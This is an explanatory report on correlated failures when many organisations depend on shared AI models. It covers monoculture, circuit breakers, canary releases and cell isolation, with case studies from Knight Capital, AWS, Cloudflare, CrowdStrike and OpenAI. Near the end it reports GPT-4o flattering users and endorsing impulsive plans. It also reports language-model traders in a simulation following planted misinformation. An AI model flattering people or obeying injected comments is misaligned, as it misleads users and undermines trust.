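To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and evaluators rank the best one first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

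| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, yet two firms that use it get 1.236 each instead of 1.241. This supports the claim that buyers left alone can choose too little diversity. The loss is under half a percent, though, and it disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators.

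Later work found limits on the damage from monoculture. According to Hedden and Raghavan, when firms can choose freely among ranking methods, the best possible total welfare is at most twice what they achieve, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also proves a bound for a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

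### Why hiring is a poor guide to outages

Raghavan helped prove the theorem, and five years later he and the philosopher Brian Hedden defended monoculture against most of the objections to it. Their defense is strong for hiring, but much of it depends on features of hiring that outages don't have.

The most common objection to standardization is that a shared algorithm rejects the same people everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs is fixed. If 90 firms hire one person each from 100 candidates, ten are left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are, and nobody can say in general which group would do worse.

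Outages have no such fixed total. When one hospital's model fails, no other hospital's model starts working, so ten hospitals can all lose service at once. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the answer changes without a fixed total, and give the example of film awards, where judges who all used one ranking would give every prize to the same actor. They leave medicine to future work.

They also rely on competition. A firm that finds good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks gains an advantage, so firms have a reason to look for other information. This incentive only partly applies to outages. An online shop that stays open while its rivals are down wins their customers, but a hospital in that position gets a crowded emergency department, which gives it little incentive to buy a different model.

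Competition may also work less well once AI agents make the choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended prompts, such as "name a city", and rewarded them for answering differently from another player. Two people gave the same answer 3.5% of the time, and two copies of the same model did so 27% of the time. Two different models matched less often than two copies of the same model, but more often than two people.

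Hedden and Raghavan concede that many independent algorithms are more accurate than a single one of the same quality. But in their simulations with 1,000 candidates, an ensemble, one shared algorithm that averages the others' scores, was more accurate still. They admit that building one may be impractical. An ensemble is a serious alternative to diversity across a sector for correctness failures, as long as the pooled models don't all make the same mistake. It's still a risk for availability failures, because it is one service that can go down.

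The objection they find most compelling concerns learning. If a shared algorithm underrates a good candidate early on, that person may never get another chance, but with several separate algorithms they might. In their simulations, separate algorithms found good candidates more reliably than a single ordinary one. This matters for hiring and film recommendations but has little to do with outages.

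One objection to the arguments for diversity, which applies equally to hiring and outages, is that they assume independent errors. The case for diversity as a protection against outages therefore depends on how fast harm grows as more organizations fail together, and on how independent their systems are.

### What a rule could require

No jurisdiction appears to require organizations in a sector to use different AI models. Possible rules differ in who would have to change and which failures they would prevent.

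A market-share cap would limit how much of a sector's essential work one model can do. For the ten hospitals, a 50% cap would allow the split into two groups of five, which makes large failures more common. A 40% cap would require at least three models. Once a model reached its limit, somebody would have to turn away the next hospital, which might then end up with a worse model.

Buying from several vendors is easier when one body buys for everyone. A health authority that runs all ten hospitals already bears the consequences when they all fail, so it has a reason to split its contracts among vendors even without a new law. It can also assign the weaker models to where they would do the least harm. The Air Force was also a single buyer, but it judged uniformity more valuable than diversity.

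If a second source were required, each hospital could keep the best model but would have to maintain a working backup. If the main model is down 2% of the time and an independent backup 3%, both are down only 0.06% of the time. If their outages have a correlation of 0.3, both are down about 0.8% of the time, still well below the 2% for a single model. This assumes that the backup can serve all ten hospitals at once. A second source does not protect against wrong answers that no one has noticed.

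Capital charges would make a bank or insurer hold more of its own money if it depended on a provider that many others also used. Firms that could switch cheaply would do so, and the rest would hold the extra capital. But the regulator would have to base the charge on correlations that researchers have barely measured. The extra capital would also cover losses but not restore service, and hospitals have no comparable capital rules to build on.

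A required second source looks the most promising of the four rules for availability failures, because it cuts total downtime as well as simultaneous failures without making anyone give up the better model. Caps and divided contracts do more against correctness failures, but only if the models make different mistakes. All four rules need a test of what counts as different, since two products with different names may run on the same model. The Air Force workshop found no sound way to measure diversity in software.

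## Speed limits and circuit breakers

Diversity and second sources make it rarer for many systems to fail at once, but they do little to limit the damage once a failure has begun. If an automated process makes *r* harmful decisions a minute, and people need *T* minutes to notice and stop it, it makes *r* × *T* harmful decisions in total. When feedback causes each bad decision to lead to more, *r* rises while people are still looking for the fault, so doubling *T* more than doubles the harm.

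A speed limit keeps *r* low. A circuit breaker, which halts an automated process when a measurement crosses a threshold, shortens *T*. Financial markets have used both for decades, and two failures in those markets show how much damage a fast process can do.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital made mistaken trades for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $170,000 a second. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the cause in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

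A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market. The eighth still had a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a flag that switched it on. The function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and never retested the function. So the server kept trading, and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

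Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, and at the average rate it would have passed the limit in under a second. Staff watched the positions grow on a screen that did not display the limits.

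They then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. One attempted fix removed the new code from the seven good servers, which set off the old function on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting the system before looking for the fault would have prevented much of the loss.

### The flash crash

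The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved feedback between trading volume and a selling program. According to the official account by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. These are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even when the extra volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

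The traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers could not absorb so much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000, and the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were almost back where they had started.

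The five-second pause was too short for a person to work out what was happening, but traders and their programs could still place and cancel orders during it. Trading then restarted with an auction, which gave buyers a chance to return. Slides from the SEC and CFTC (2010) show the rebound starting at the pause, although low prices might have brought buyers back anyway.

The pause also covered only one market, and halting one part of a connected system does not undo what has already spread to the rest. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

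### What triggers each market device

No market-wide halt was triggered during the flash crash, according to official findings quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. Regulators later lowered the thresholds for these halts and added price bands for single stocks. The main mechanisms differ in what triggers them and how long they last.

| Device | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Trading stops for 15 minutes at 7% and 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% |
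| US price band on a single stock | The price stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds; the band is usually 5% or 10% either side of the last five minutes' average | Trading in that stock stops for five minutes |
| CME pause | A chain of automatic orders would move the price beyond a set range, which was 6 index points for the E-mini in 2010 | Trading stops for 5 to 20 seconds, then restarts with an auction |
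| Broker's order controls | An order has an abnormal size or price, duplicates another, or would breach a credit or capital limit | Software rejects the order before it reaches the exchange |
| Deliberate delay | None; it applies to every order | At the US exchange IEX, orders wait 350 millionths of a second |
| Batch auction | The clock, for example every tenth of a second | All orders collected since the last auction trade at one price |

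Crossing either of the first two market-wide thresholds does not stop trading after 3:25 p.m. Under a 2010 SEC rule, Knight should have had the order controls. These also cover errors that build up over a short period, which matters because each of Knight's orders could look reasonable on its own. European law goes further and requires exchanges to be able to slow incoming orders when their systems near capacity.

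Deliberate delays and batch auctions are meant to reduce the advantage of being slightly faster than everyone else, and they are far too brief for anyone to judge a trade. An AI system that makes thousands of loan decisions an hour would need something closer to a market-wide halt or a broker's capital limit.

### The magnet effect

A trading halt that investors can see coming may cause the rush to sell that it is meant to prevent. Investors who fear being unable to sell during the halt sell before it, which pushes the price toward the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

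China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7%, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The breaker closed the market on 4 January, its first day in force, and again on 7 January, half an hour after the opening. On 7 January, prices reached the 7% limit only one minute after the first halt, DW reported. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. According to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator said that the magnet effect had sped up the fall, but that the breaker was not the main cause.

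Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled mathematically how investors behave as a trading halt approaches. In their model, a halt forces investors to keep their shares through bad news, so fewer people want to hold shares as the threshold nears, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. They tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility rose as prices neared the threshold, and rose faster the closer they got (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

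It is hard to tell how much of this the breaker causes, because a market that has just fallen 5% would be volatile even without one. The evidence also conflicts. The WFE, the exchanges' trade association, studied the four US halts of March 2020 and found that traders held back just before them. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the Chinese halts added to volatility, but an analysis of intraday Chinese prices found no magnet effect between the two thresholds.

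The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the March 2020 halts calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of exchanges and their industry regulator, advised by large trading and investment firms. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the 2024 study, thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts, but there is no way to rerun those days to check.

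There is more agreement on design. Chen told Vereckey that thresholds should be wider where prices normally move more, and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. China instead set a tight first threshold in a volatile market, with only two percentage points between the first halt and closure, compared with 13 in the US. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, in theory, that a trigger based on volatility reduces the side effects.

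The magnet effect matters for AI when people can see a halt coming and gain by acting first. If a benefits agency announced that its system would stop after 10,000 approvals a day, applicants would rush to apply each morning. The agency could avoid this by letting people keep their place in line. A model that reads loan applications gains nothing comparable by working faster before a halt.

### Circuit breakers in software

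Programmers borrowed the name for a device that sits between a program and a service it uses, such as an AI model. It has three states, named after an electrical circuit:

- **Closed:** requests go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** after too many failures, say 10 of the last 20 requests, the breaker rejects requests immediately without contacting the service.
- **Half-open:** after a wait of perhaps 30 seconds, the breaker lets a few test requests through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again.

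The breaker's open state gives the failing service time to recover and immediately signals the program to use a backup. Without a breaker, programs often keep retrying, which can turn a small fault into a cascade. If a request passes through three layers of software and each tries up to four times, one user's request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to a service that is already failing.

Waiting longer before each retry reduces this load. A program waits one second before its first retry, then two, four and eight. It also adds a random amount to each wait so that thousands of programs that failed together don't all retry at the same moment.

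Services use rate limits to cap how many requests they accept from each customer. A common method gives each customer a store of tokens and removes one for each request. If the store holds 100 tokens and refills at 10 a second, a customer can send a burst of 100 requests but no more than 700 in any minute. This protects a provider when a rival's customers suddenly arrive. But if a company switches to its backup during an outage, the backup may reject most of its requests unless the company has arranged a higher limit in advance.

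All of these tools respond to errors, delays or volume. An ordinary software circuit breaker counts a wrong answer that arrives on time as a success, so it keeps letting requests through while the answers are wrong.

### When the guard causes the outage

Two OpenAI outages in 2026 show that guards can fail or make a failure worse. On 2 June, a configuration change made an internal service repeatedly connect to a shared system and use up its capacity. The problem spread to a component that supports rate limiting for Codex. According to OpenAI (2026), Codex then rejected valid requests as if customers had sent too many. The rejections stopped after about 50 minutes, but problems in other products lasted until just after midnight.

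The designers of a rate limiter have to decide what happens when the limiter itself breaks. If it rejects every request, it causes an outage, and the false "too many requests" errors may lead customers' software to wait instead of switching to a backup. If it lets every request through, the system loses its protection when it may already be overloaded. A simple fixed limit on each server, used only when the main limiter fails, would avoid both extremes.

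The other outage, on 23 July, began with the failed network maintenance at an outside provider. Service had started to recover by 11:16 a.m. Pacific time. The provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, then activated in additional regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic. Engineers had to get the protection lifted and the network limits raised, and service did not fully recover until 2:26 p.m. OpenAI did not say what triggered the protection. Many programs reconnecting at once may have looked like an attack. If so, the protection was most likely to activate by mistake during a recovery, when it could do the most harm.

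### Language-model agents in a simulated market

AI agents can also create a feedback loop by reacting the same way to the same information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models as traders.

They first gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each model's response that the gap between price and fair value explained. What remained was correlated across models, and more strongly for more capable ones. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, which fits the earlier evidence that changing companies adds little. If these leftover responses have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average across *N* models is

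(1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of models grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated the second term at 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, so even an unlimited number of such models would leave about half of a single model's variance. The link with capability is less certain, because the 21 pairs they compared came from only seven models.

They then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random, and each simulation used copies of a single model. As language models replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely.

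Misinformation reversed this result in another set of runs, where every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the fair-value signal was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when all were random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models by general benchmarks, traded in the right direction 42% of the time.

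The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result may partly reflect obedience rather than poor judgment. The experiment had only three runs for each setting, and it included no people or differently informed programs that might have profited by correcting the price. Real markets have many linked assets and traders who adapt. The experiment shows that shared misinformation can turn helpful agents into harmful ones, but not how often this would happen in practice.

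Ross and colleagues did not test halts or speed limits. A halt alone would probably have done little in their market, because agents that read the same false comments afterwards would have started selling again. A halt is more useful if someone checks the information before trading resumes.

### Which AI decisions can wait

Holding decisions before they take effect can give people time to check them. If a fault produces *r* wrong decisions an hour, people find it after *T* hours, and each decision waits *D* hours, then *r* × (*T* − *D*) wrong decisions take effect, or none if *D* is at least as long as *T*. With 100 wrong decisions an hour and six hours to find the fault, 600 take effect without a hold and 200 with a four-hour hold. But this works only if someone examines the decisions while they wait, because if an agency learns of mistakes from complaints, a four-hour hold also delays the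 complaints by four hours.

Lending can usually bear such a delay, since a mortgage applicant who has waited three weeks loses little by waiting another day. Most procurement can too. A company could hold large orders and payments to new suppliers overnight while routine orders go through, with an exception for urgent goods such as medicines. Benefits need more care, because a late payment can leave someone unable to pay rent. An agency could hold new refusals and cuts for review but continue existing payments during a halt.

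There is no time for this on a power grid, where protective equipment has to disconnect a damaged line within about a tenth of a second, before the fault damages other equipment or destabilizes the grid. Cyber defenses often have to respond within seconds too, since an intruder can use any delay to reach more machines.

For these tasks, it makes more sense to limit how much the system can do without a person's approval. A security system might isolate 20 computers by itself but need permission to isolate 200. After the July outage, OpenAI said it would work with its provider on more targeted attack protection, which would limit harm in a similar way. However, a real attack may spread beyond the first 20 computers while the system waits for permission.

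### A trigger for wrong answers

A breaker for correctness failures needs a signal other than error messages. The simplest signal is a mismatch between inputs and outputs. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Such a comparison would have exposed the fault almost immediately. An insurer could halt payments if the total paid exceeded the total claimed. That check would catch extra or inflated payments but not a plausible refusal of a valid claim.

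A breaker can also trip on a change in the pattern of decisions. Suppose a lender normally approves 70% of applications and handles 400 an hour. Chance alone gives the hourly approval rate a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 400), or about 2.3 percentage points. A breaker set at three standard deviations would trip below about 63% or above about 77%. It would catch a model that suddenly refused everyone under 30, but a fault that moved the rate by two points would reach three standard deviations only if about 12 hours of decisions were pooled. The breaker would miss a fault that caused equal numbers of wrong approvals and wrong refusals, because the rate would not change.

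Test cases with known answers can catch faults that leave the averages unchanged. An insurer worried about the date mix-up described earlier could add a few invented claims dated 3 April and check that the model never reads them as 4 March. Such tests give a warning within minutes, but only for mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

More sensitive triggers also cause more false alarms. The lender's breaker would trip by chance in about 0.27% of hours, or 24 times a year if it ran day and night. Staff who face frequent false alarms tend to switch the breaker off, so a sensitive breaker is practical only if people can easily take over the work during each halt.

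## Firebreaks and staged releases

A speed limit slows the harm from a fault and a circuit breaker ends it sooner, but neither controls the share of users the fault reaches, which is called its blast radius. If that share is *f*, the *r* × *T* harmful decisions from the previous section fall to *f* × *r* × *T*.

Engineers use firebreaks and staged releases to keep *f* small. Firebreaks split a system into separate parts so that a fault in one part stays there. Staged releases give a change to a few users first so that its maker can find a mistake before everyone has it.

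### Coupling and modularity

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described how the links between parts decide whether a fault spreads. Two parts are tightly coupled if trouble in one quickly and directly affects the other because there is no slack between them. Steps can't wait, their order is fixed and nothing can stand in for a missing part. In a loosely coupled system, delays, spare stock or alternative methods give people time to respond. An insurer that pays claims the moment a model approves them is tightly coupled to the model. The coupling is looser if approved claims wait overnight in a list that staff can also work through.

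Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen sometimes in tightly coupled systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee. He also warned that safety devices can add to those interactions. On 23 July, for example, attack protection cut off OpenAI's traffic.

Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), explained the value of modules with a story about two watchmakers. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever a customer interrupts. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, a watchmaker who builds the whole watch as a single assembly succeeds in 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of attempts, or about 43 in a million. One who builds stable modules of ten parts completes a module in 90% of attempts (0.99¹⁰) and loses only a few minutes' work when interrupted.

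Simon called most complex systems "nearly decomposable", meaning that each part affects parts in its own module much more than it affects parts in other modules. The few links between modules matter most in an outage.

### Cells and shuffle sharding

Cloud companies build modules by running several complete copies of a service, called cells, each with its own customers. A simple rule, based for example on the account number, sends each request to the right cell. With 20 equal cells, a fault that stays in one cell reaches 5% of customers. *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns of two ways to lose this protection. If a complicated service decides which cell gets each request, that service becomes the weak point, and if cells call one another, they are no longer independent.

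An AI provider could give each cell its own login service, request router and model servers. A crashed router or an overload would then stop only one cell. But a flaw in training would still affect every cell that ran the same model.

Shuffle sharding improves on fixed cells by giving each customer a different combination of servers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* uses an example with eight servers, two per customer. Suppose one customer sends a request that crashes any server that handles it. If all customers share all eight servers, the request can crash them one after another as the remaining servers take over the work. With four fixed pairs, the request crashes one pair and cuts off the quarter of customers who use that pair.

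But eight servers can form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs. If customers are spread evenly over all 28, only 1 in 28 has the same pair as the troublesome customer and loses both servers. Another 12 of the 28 pairs include one of the two crashed servers. Customers on those pairs stay online only if their software retries on the other server and that server has room. More customers therefore notice a problem than with fixed pairs (13 in 28 versus 7 in 28), but far fewer lose service.

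The advantage depends on what causes the crash. If two of the eight servers fail at random, the average share of customers cut off is 1 in 28 under either arrangement. With fixed pairs, the two failures hit the same pair one time in seven, cutting off a quarter of customers, and otherwise cut off nobody. Shuffle sharding replaces that occasional large outage with a small one every time, which is still better if harm grows faster than the number of customers affected.

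The number of possible server combinations grows quickly as servers are added. Amazon's Route 53, which directs internet traffic to websites, has 2,048 virtual servers and gives each website four. That allows about 730 billion combinations, enough for Amazon to ensure that no two websites share more than two servers.

### When links help

Separation also makes a system less able to absorb small shocks, because its parts have fewer links through which to share them. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proves this for banks that lend to one another. When losses are small, a densely connected network is the most stable, because many banks share them. When losses exceed a certain size, the same connections cause banks to fail that would have survived in a more divided network.

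The same tradeoff applies to computing. Suppose ten cells can each handle 100 requests a second and normally receive 90. If one cell's customers send 50 more, it has to turn away 40 requests a second, although the other nine cells have room for 90 more between them. A single pool would handle all 950 requests.

If the surge is 150, the pool receives 1,050 requests and can handle only 1,000. If it rejected only the extra 50, it would still do better than separate cells, since a cell on its own would have to reject 140. But overloaded servers often slow down or crash, and customers' retries add to the load, so the pool may stop working for all customers.

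Capping how much capacity cells share keeps much of both benefits. If each cell lends at most five requests a second, the busy cell gains 45 on top of its own spare 10, enough to absorb the surge of 50. It still fails in the surge of 150, but the load on the other cells never exceeds 95. Grid operators face a similar choice when they decide whether to split a power network into islands.

### One plan for three workers

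Two large outages in late 2025 began in components shared by systems that were supposed to be separate. An outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region began on 19 October, lasted about 15 hours and disrupted Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. AWS traced it to the system that updates the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database.

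For redundancy, that system ran three copies of a program independently in three groups of data centers, and each could update the addresses alone. But all three worked from the same series of plans and wrote to the same record. As AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains, one copy was unusually delayed. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the main address, another copy had installed a much newer plan. The delayed copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other copy then cleaned up outdated plans and deleted the one now in use, which left the database with no address. None of the three copies could repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand.

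AWS engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the failure had already spread to other systems. A system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it tried to reconnect to so many at once that the attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, new servers were joining before their network settings arrived, so health checks marked healthy equipment as faulty and automatic failover removed working capacity. Engineers fixed that by switching the failover off.

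Separation protected some customers. Servers that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their database in other regions could use those copies. But users who logged in to Amazon's Redshift data warehouse with a common type of account had trouble in every region for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up those accounts in Northern Virginia.

AWS's customer support site switched to its second region as planned, but it still locked people out because a system that supplied account details was returning wrong data. The site could bypass that system if it failed to respond (an availability failure), but not if it returned wrong data (a correctness failure).

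### A file that went everywhere

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019. Its machines are in hundreds of cities, but they all received the same file every few minutes. The file listed the features a machine-learning model used to judge whether a request came from a bot.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that a change to database permissions filled a file with duplicate rows. The file then exceeded a limit of 200 features, and the software that read it crashed. Errors began at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was back to normal by 14:30.

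Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but this didn't limit the damage because each file the database produced went to the whole network. A new file was produced every five minutes, and it was good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, which made engineers suspect an attack. To contain a fault, a company has to release what a change produces in stages, as well as the change itself.

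The file caused both kinds of failure. Cloudflare's newer traffic software returned error pages. The older version kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people.

The repair also depended on the system that had failed. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare tool that was down. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that the company's own security controls and circular dependencies kept staff from the tools they needed. By May 2026, Cloudflare had set up backup access to 18 important internal services and started running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Its software now also keeps the last working file if it can't read a new one.

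### Why separation needs staging

Separating a system into cells does not protect it from a change that reaches every cell at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* describes two such failures. Datadog, a monitoring company, ran its systems on three cloud providers, but the systems all installed the same operating system update in the same time window and failed together. At Google Cloud, a change to usage limits spread worldwide within seconds and crashed every node of a central database.

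A canary release avoids this by giving a change to a small group first. Cloudflare's process for new software is typical:

1. The team that owns the software writes a plan. It sets the size of each stage, the measurements that count as success or failure, and what to do if a stage fails.
2. The new version goes to Cloudflare's employees, then to some free users, and then to growing shares of customers.
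3. The process waits at each stage while software compares the measurements with the plan. Some services need longer waits than others.
4. If a measurement crosses its limit, the process stops. Setting the limit in advance matters because people who want to ship a product find reasons to explain away a bad number.
5. Software returns to the previous version without waiting for a person, and alerts the team if necessary.

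Releasing in stages need not mean fewer releases. In one week of April 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of its system for running customers' programs, with several moving through their stages at the same time.

The choice of canary group affects which faults a provider can find. Starting with free users limits the harm to paying customers if the new model is faulty, but free users may rarely send the requests that trigger a fault, such as 80-page insurance files. A provider can also run the new model on copies of real requests and compare its answers with the old model's, without sending the new answers to anyone. This avoids harming users, but it doubles the computing cost for those requests and doesn't show how people would react to the answers.

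### How many requests a canary needs

Suppose a new version fails on one request in 10,000. The chance that *n* requests include no failure is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

As a rule of thumb, the number of requests a canary must handle to have about a 95% chance of showing a failure at least once is three divided by the failure rate. For a failure that affects one request in 10,000, that is 30,000 requests. A service that receives a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them to the canary would need three hours.

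The flaw takes about 30,000 requests to appear whether 1% of users have the new version or all do. The canary limits the harm after that. If people need three hours to confirm the flaw and withdraw the version, a full release produces about 300 more failures in that time, and the canary about three.

The sum also assumes that someone recognizes the failure when it happens. That assumption is reasonable for a crash, but wrong answers can look like right ones, or like mistakes the old version already made. The table shows how much this matters when the flaw and the canary stay the same.

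| What the failure looks like | Canary requests needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An error message that software always records | 30,000 | 3 hours |
| A wrong answer that people report once in 100 times | 3 million | 12 days |
| A wrong answer that raises an existing error rate from 1% to 1.01% | 11 million | 6 weeks |

The last row assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm, a 5% chance of missing the change, and a comparison group on the old version that is much larger than the canary. The required sample is (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.0001², or about 11 million answers, and the calculation assumes that somebody grades all of them. A few hours of canary testing protects well against crashes but poorly against rare wrong answers.

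### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, causing one of the largest outages on record. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) notes that these were under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services. Releasing the update to a small canary group first would have exposed the fault almost at once.

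CrowdStrike staged releases of its main program, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent frequent updates about new attack methods straight to every machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on its tests in March, its automatic checker and the success of earlier updates of the same type.

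The four earlier updates had never used the faulty part, so their success was no evidence that the July update was safe. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Until July, every update had accepted anything in field 21, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July update required a specific value there, so the program read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. The automatic checker had passed the update because it was written for 21 values.

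CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed machines couldn't receive the correction. Staff had to start them in safe mode and delete the faulty file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reports. Similarly, an AI provider can restore an old model in minutes, but it can't recall the letters and payments that its customers sent while the faulty one was running. CrowdStrike now stages updates like the one that failed too, and lets customers decide when to take them.

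### A rollback that came undone

OpenAI's outage of 25 July 2026 began with a change to request routing that didn't work with the version of an internal service already in use. That service could no longer fetch user data, so people had trouble logging in to ChatGPT, Codex and the service companies use to connect to OpenAI's models. Errors started at 1:59 a.m. Pacific time, and engineers ended them at about 2:50 by restoring the previous settings.

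Engineers also tried to block the faulty settings from going out again, but the block failed because of a separate bug in the deployment system. At 4:24, an automated deployment restored the faulty settings, and the errors returned and lasted until 4:58. Engineers then repeated the rollback and applied the block correctly, according to OpenAI (2026).

Automated deployment is meant to return servers to the approved settings, so a rollback lasts only if it also changes which settings are approved. Teams can test this by starting a deployment on one server right after the rollback and checking that the restored settings stay. Knight Capital had a worse problem in 2012, when removing its new code spread the fault to seven more servers. Teams need to rehearse rollbacks in advance, with the automation running.

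OpenAI's list of improvements includes longer testing and monitoring to detect such faults before a change reaches all users. If the canary stage is too short, an automated rollout spreads the fault to the next group.

### When the measurements approve the fault

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update caused a correctness failure, in which the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Free users had the old version back by 29 April and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

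OpenAI had tested the update on a sample of users, who liked it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because of the good ratings. OpenAI later said that it had given too much weight in training to users' immediate thumbs-up responses.

A larger or longer canary would probably not have helped. People often like flattery, so more ratings would have made OpenAI more confident in a bad model. The testers' unease was the better signal, but it wasn't quantified, and no rule allowed it to stop a release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and most of them got whichever version was the default.

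Companies that build on a model can protect themselves by running their own canary release. An insurer could keep most claims on the old version for two weeks, send 5% to the new one and have staff grade a sample from both. This works only while the provider keeps the old version available. Willison (2025) noted that GPT-4o had had five major updates within about a year, so a company building on it would be testing often.

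### Small faults that lasted for weeks

Anthropic's models gave worse answers for several weeks in August and September 2025 because of three bugs. The first, on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced the other two. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. InfoQ (2025) reports that the first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

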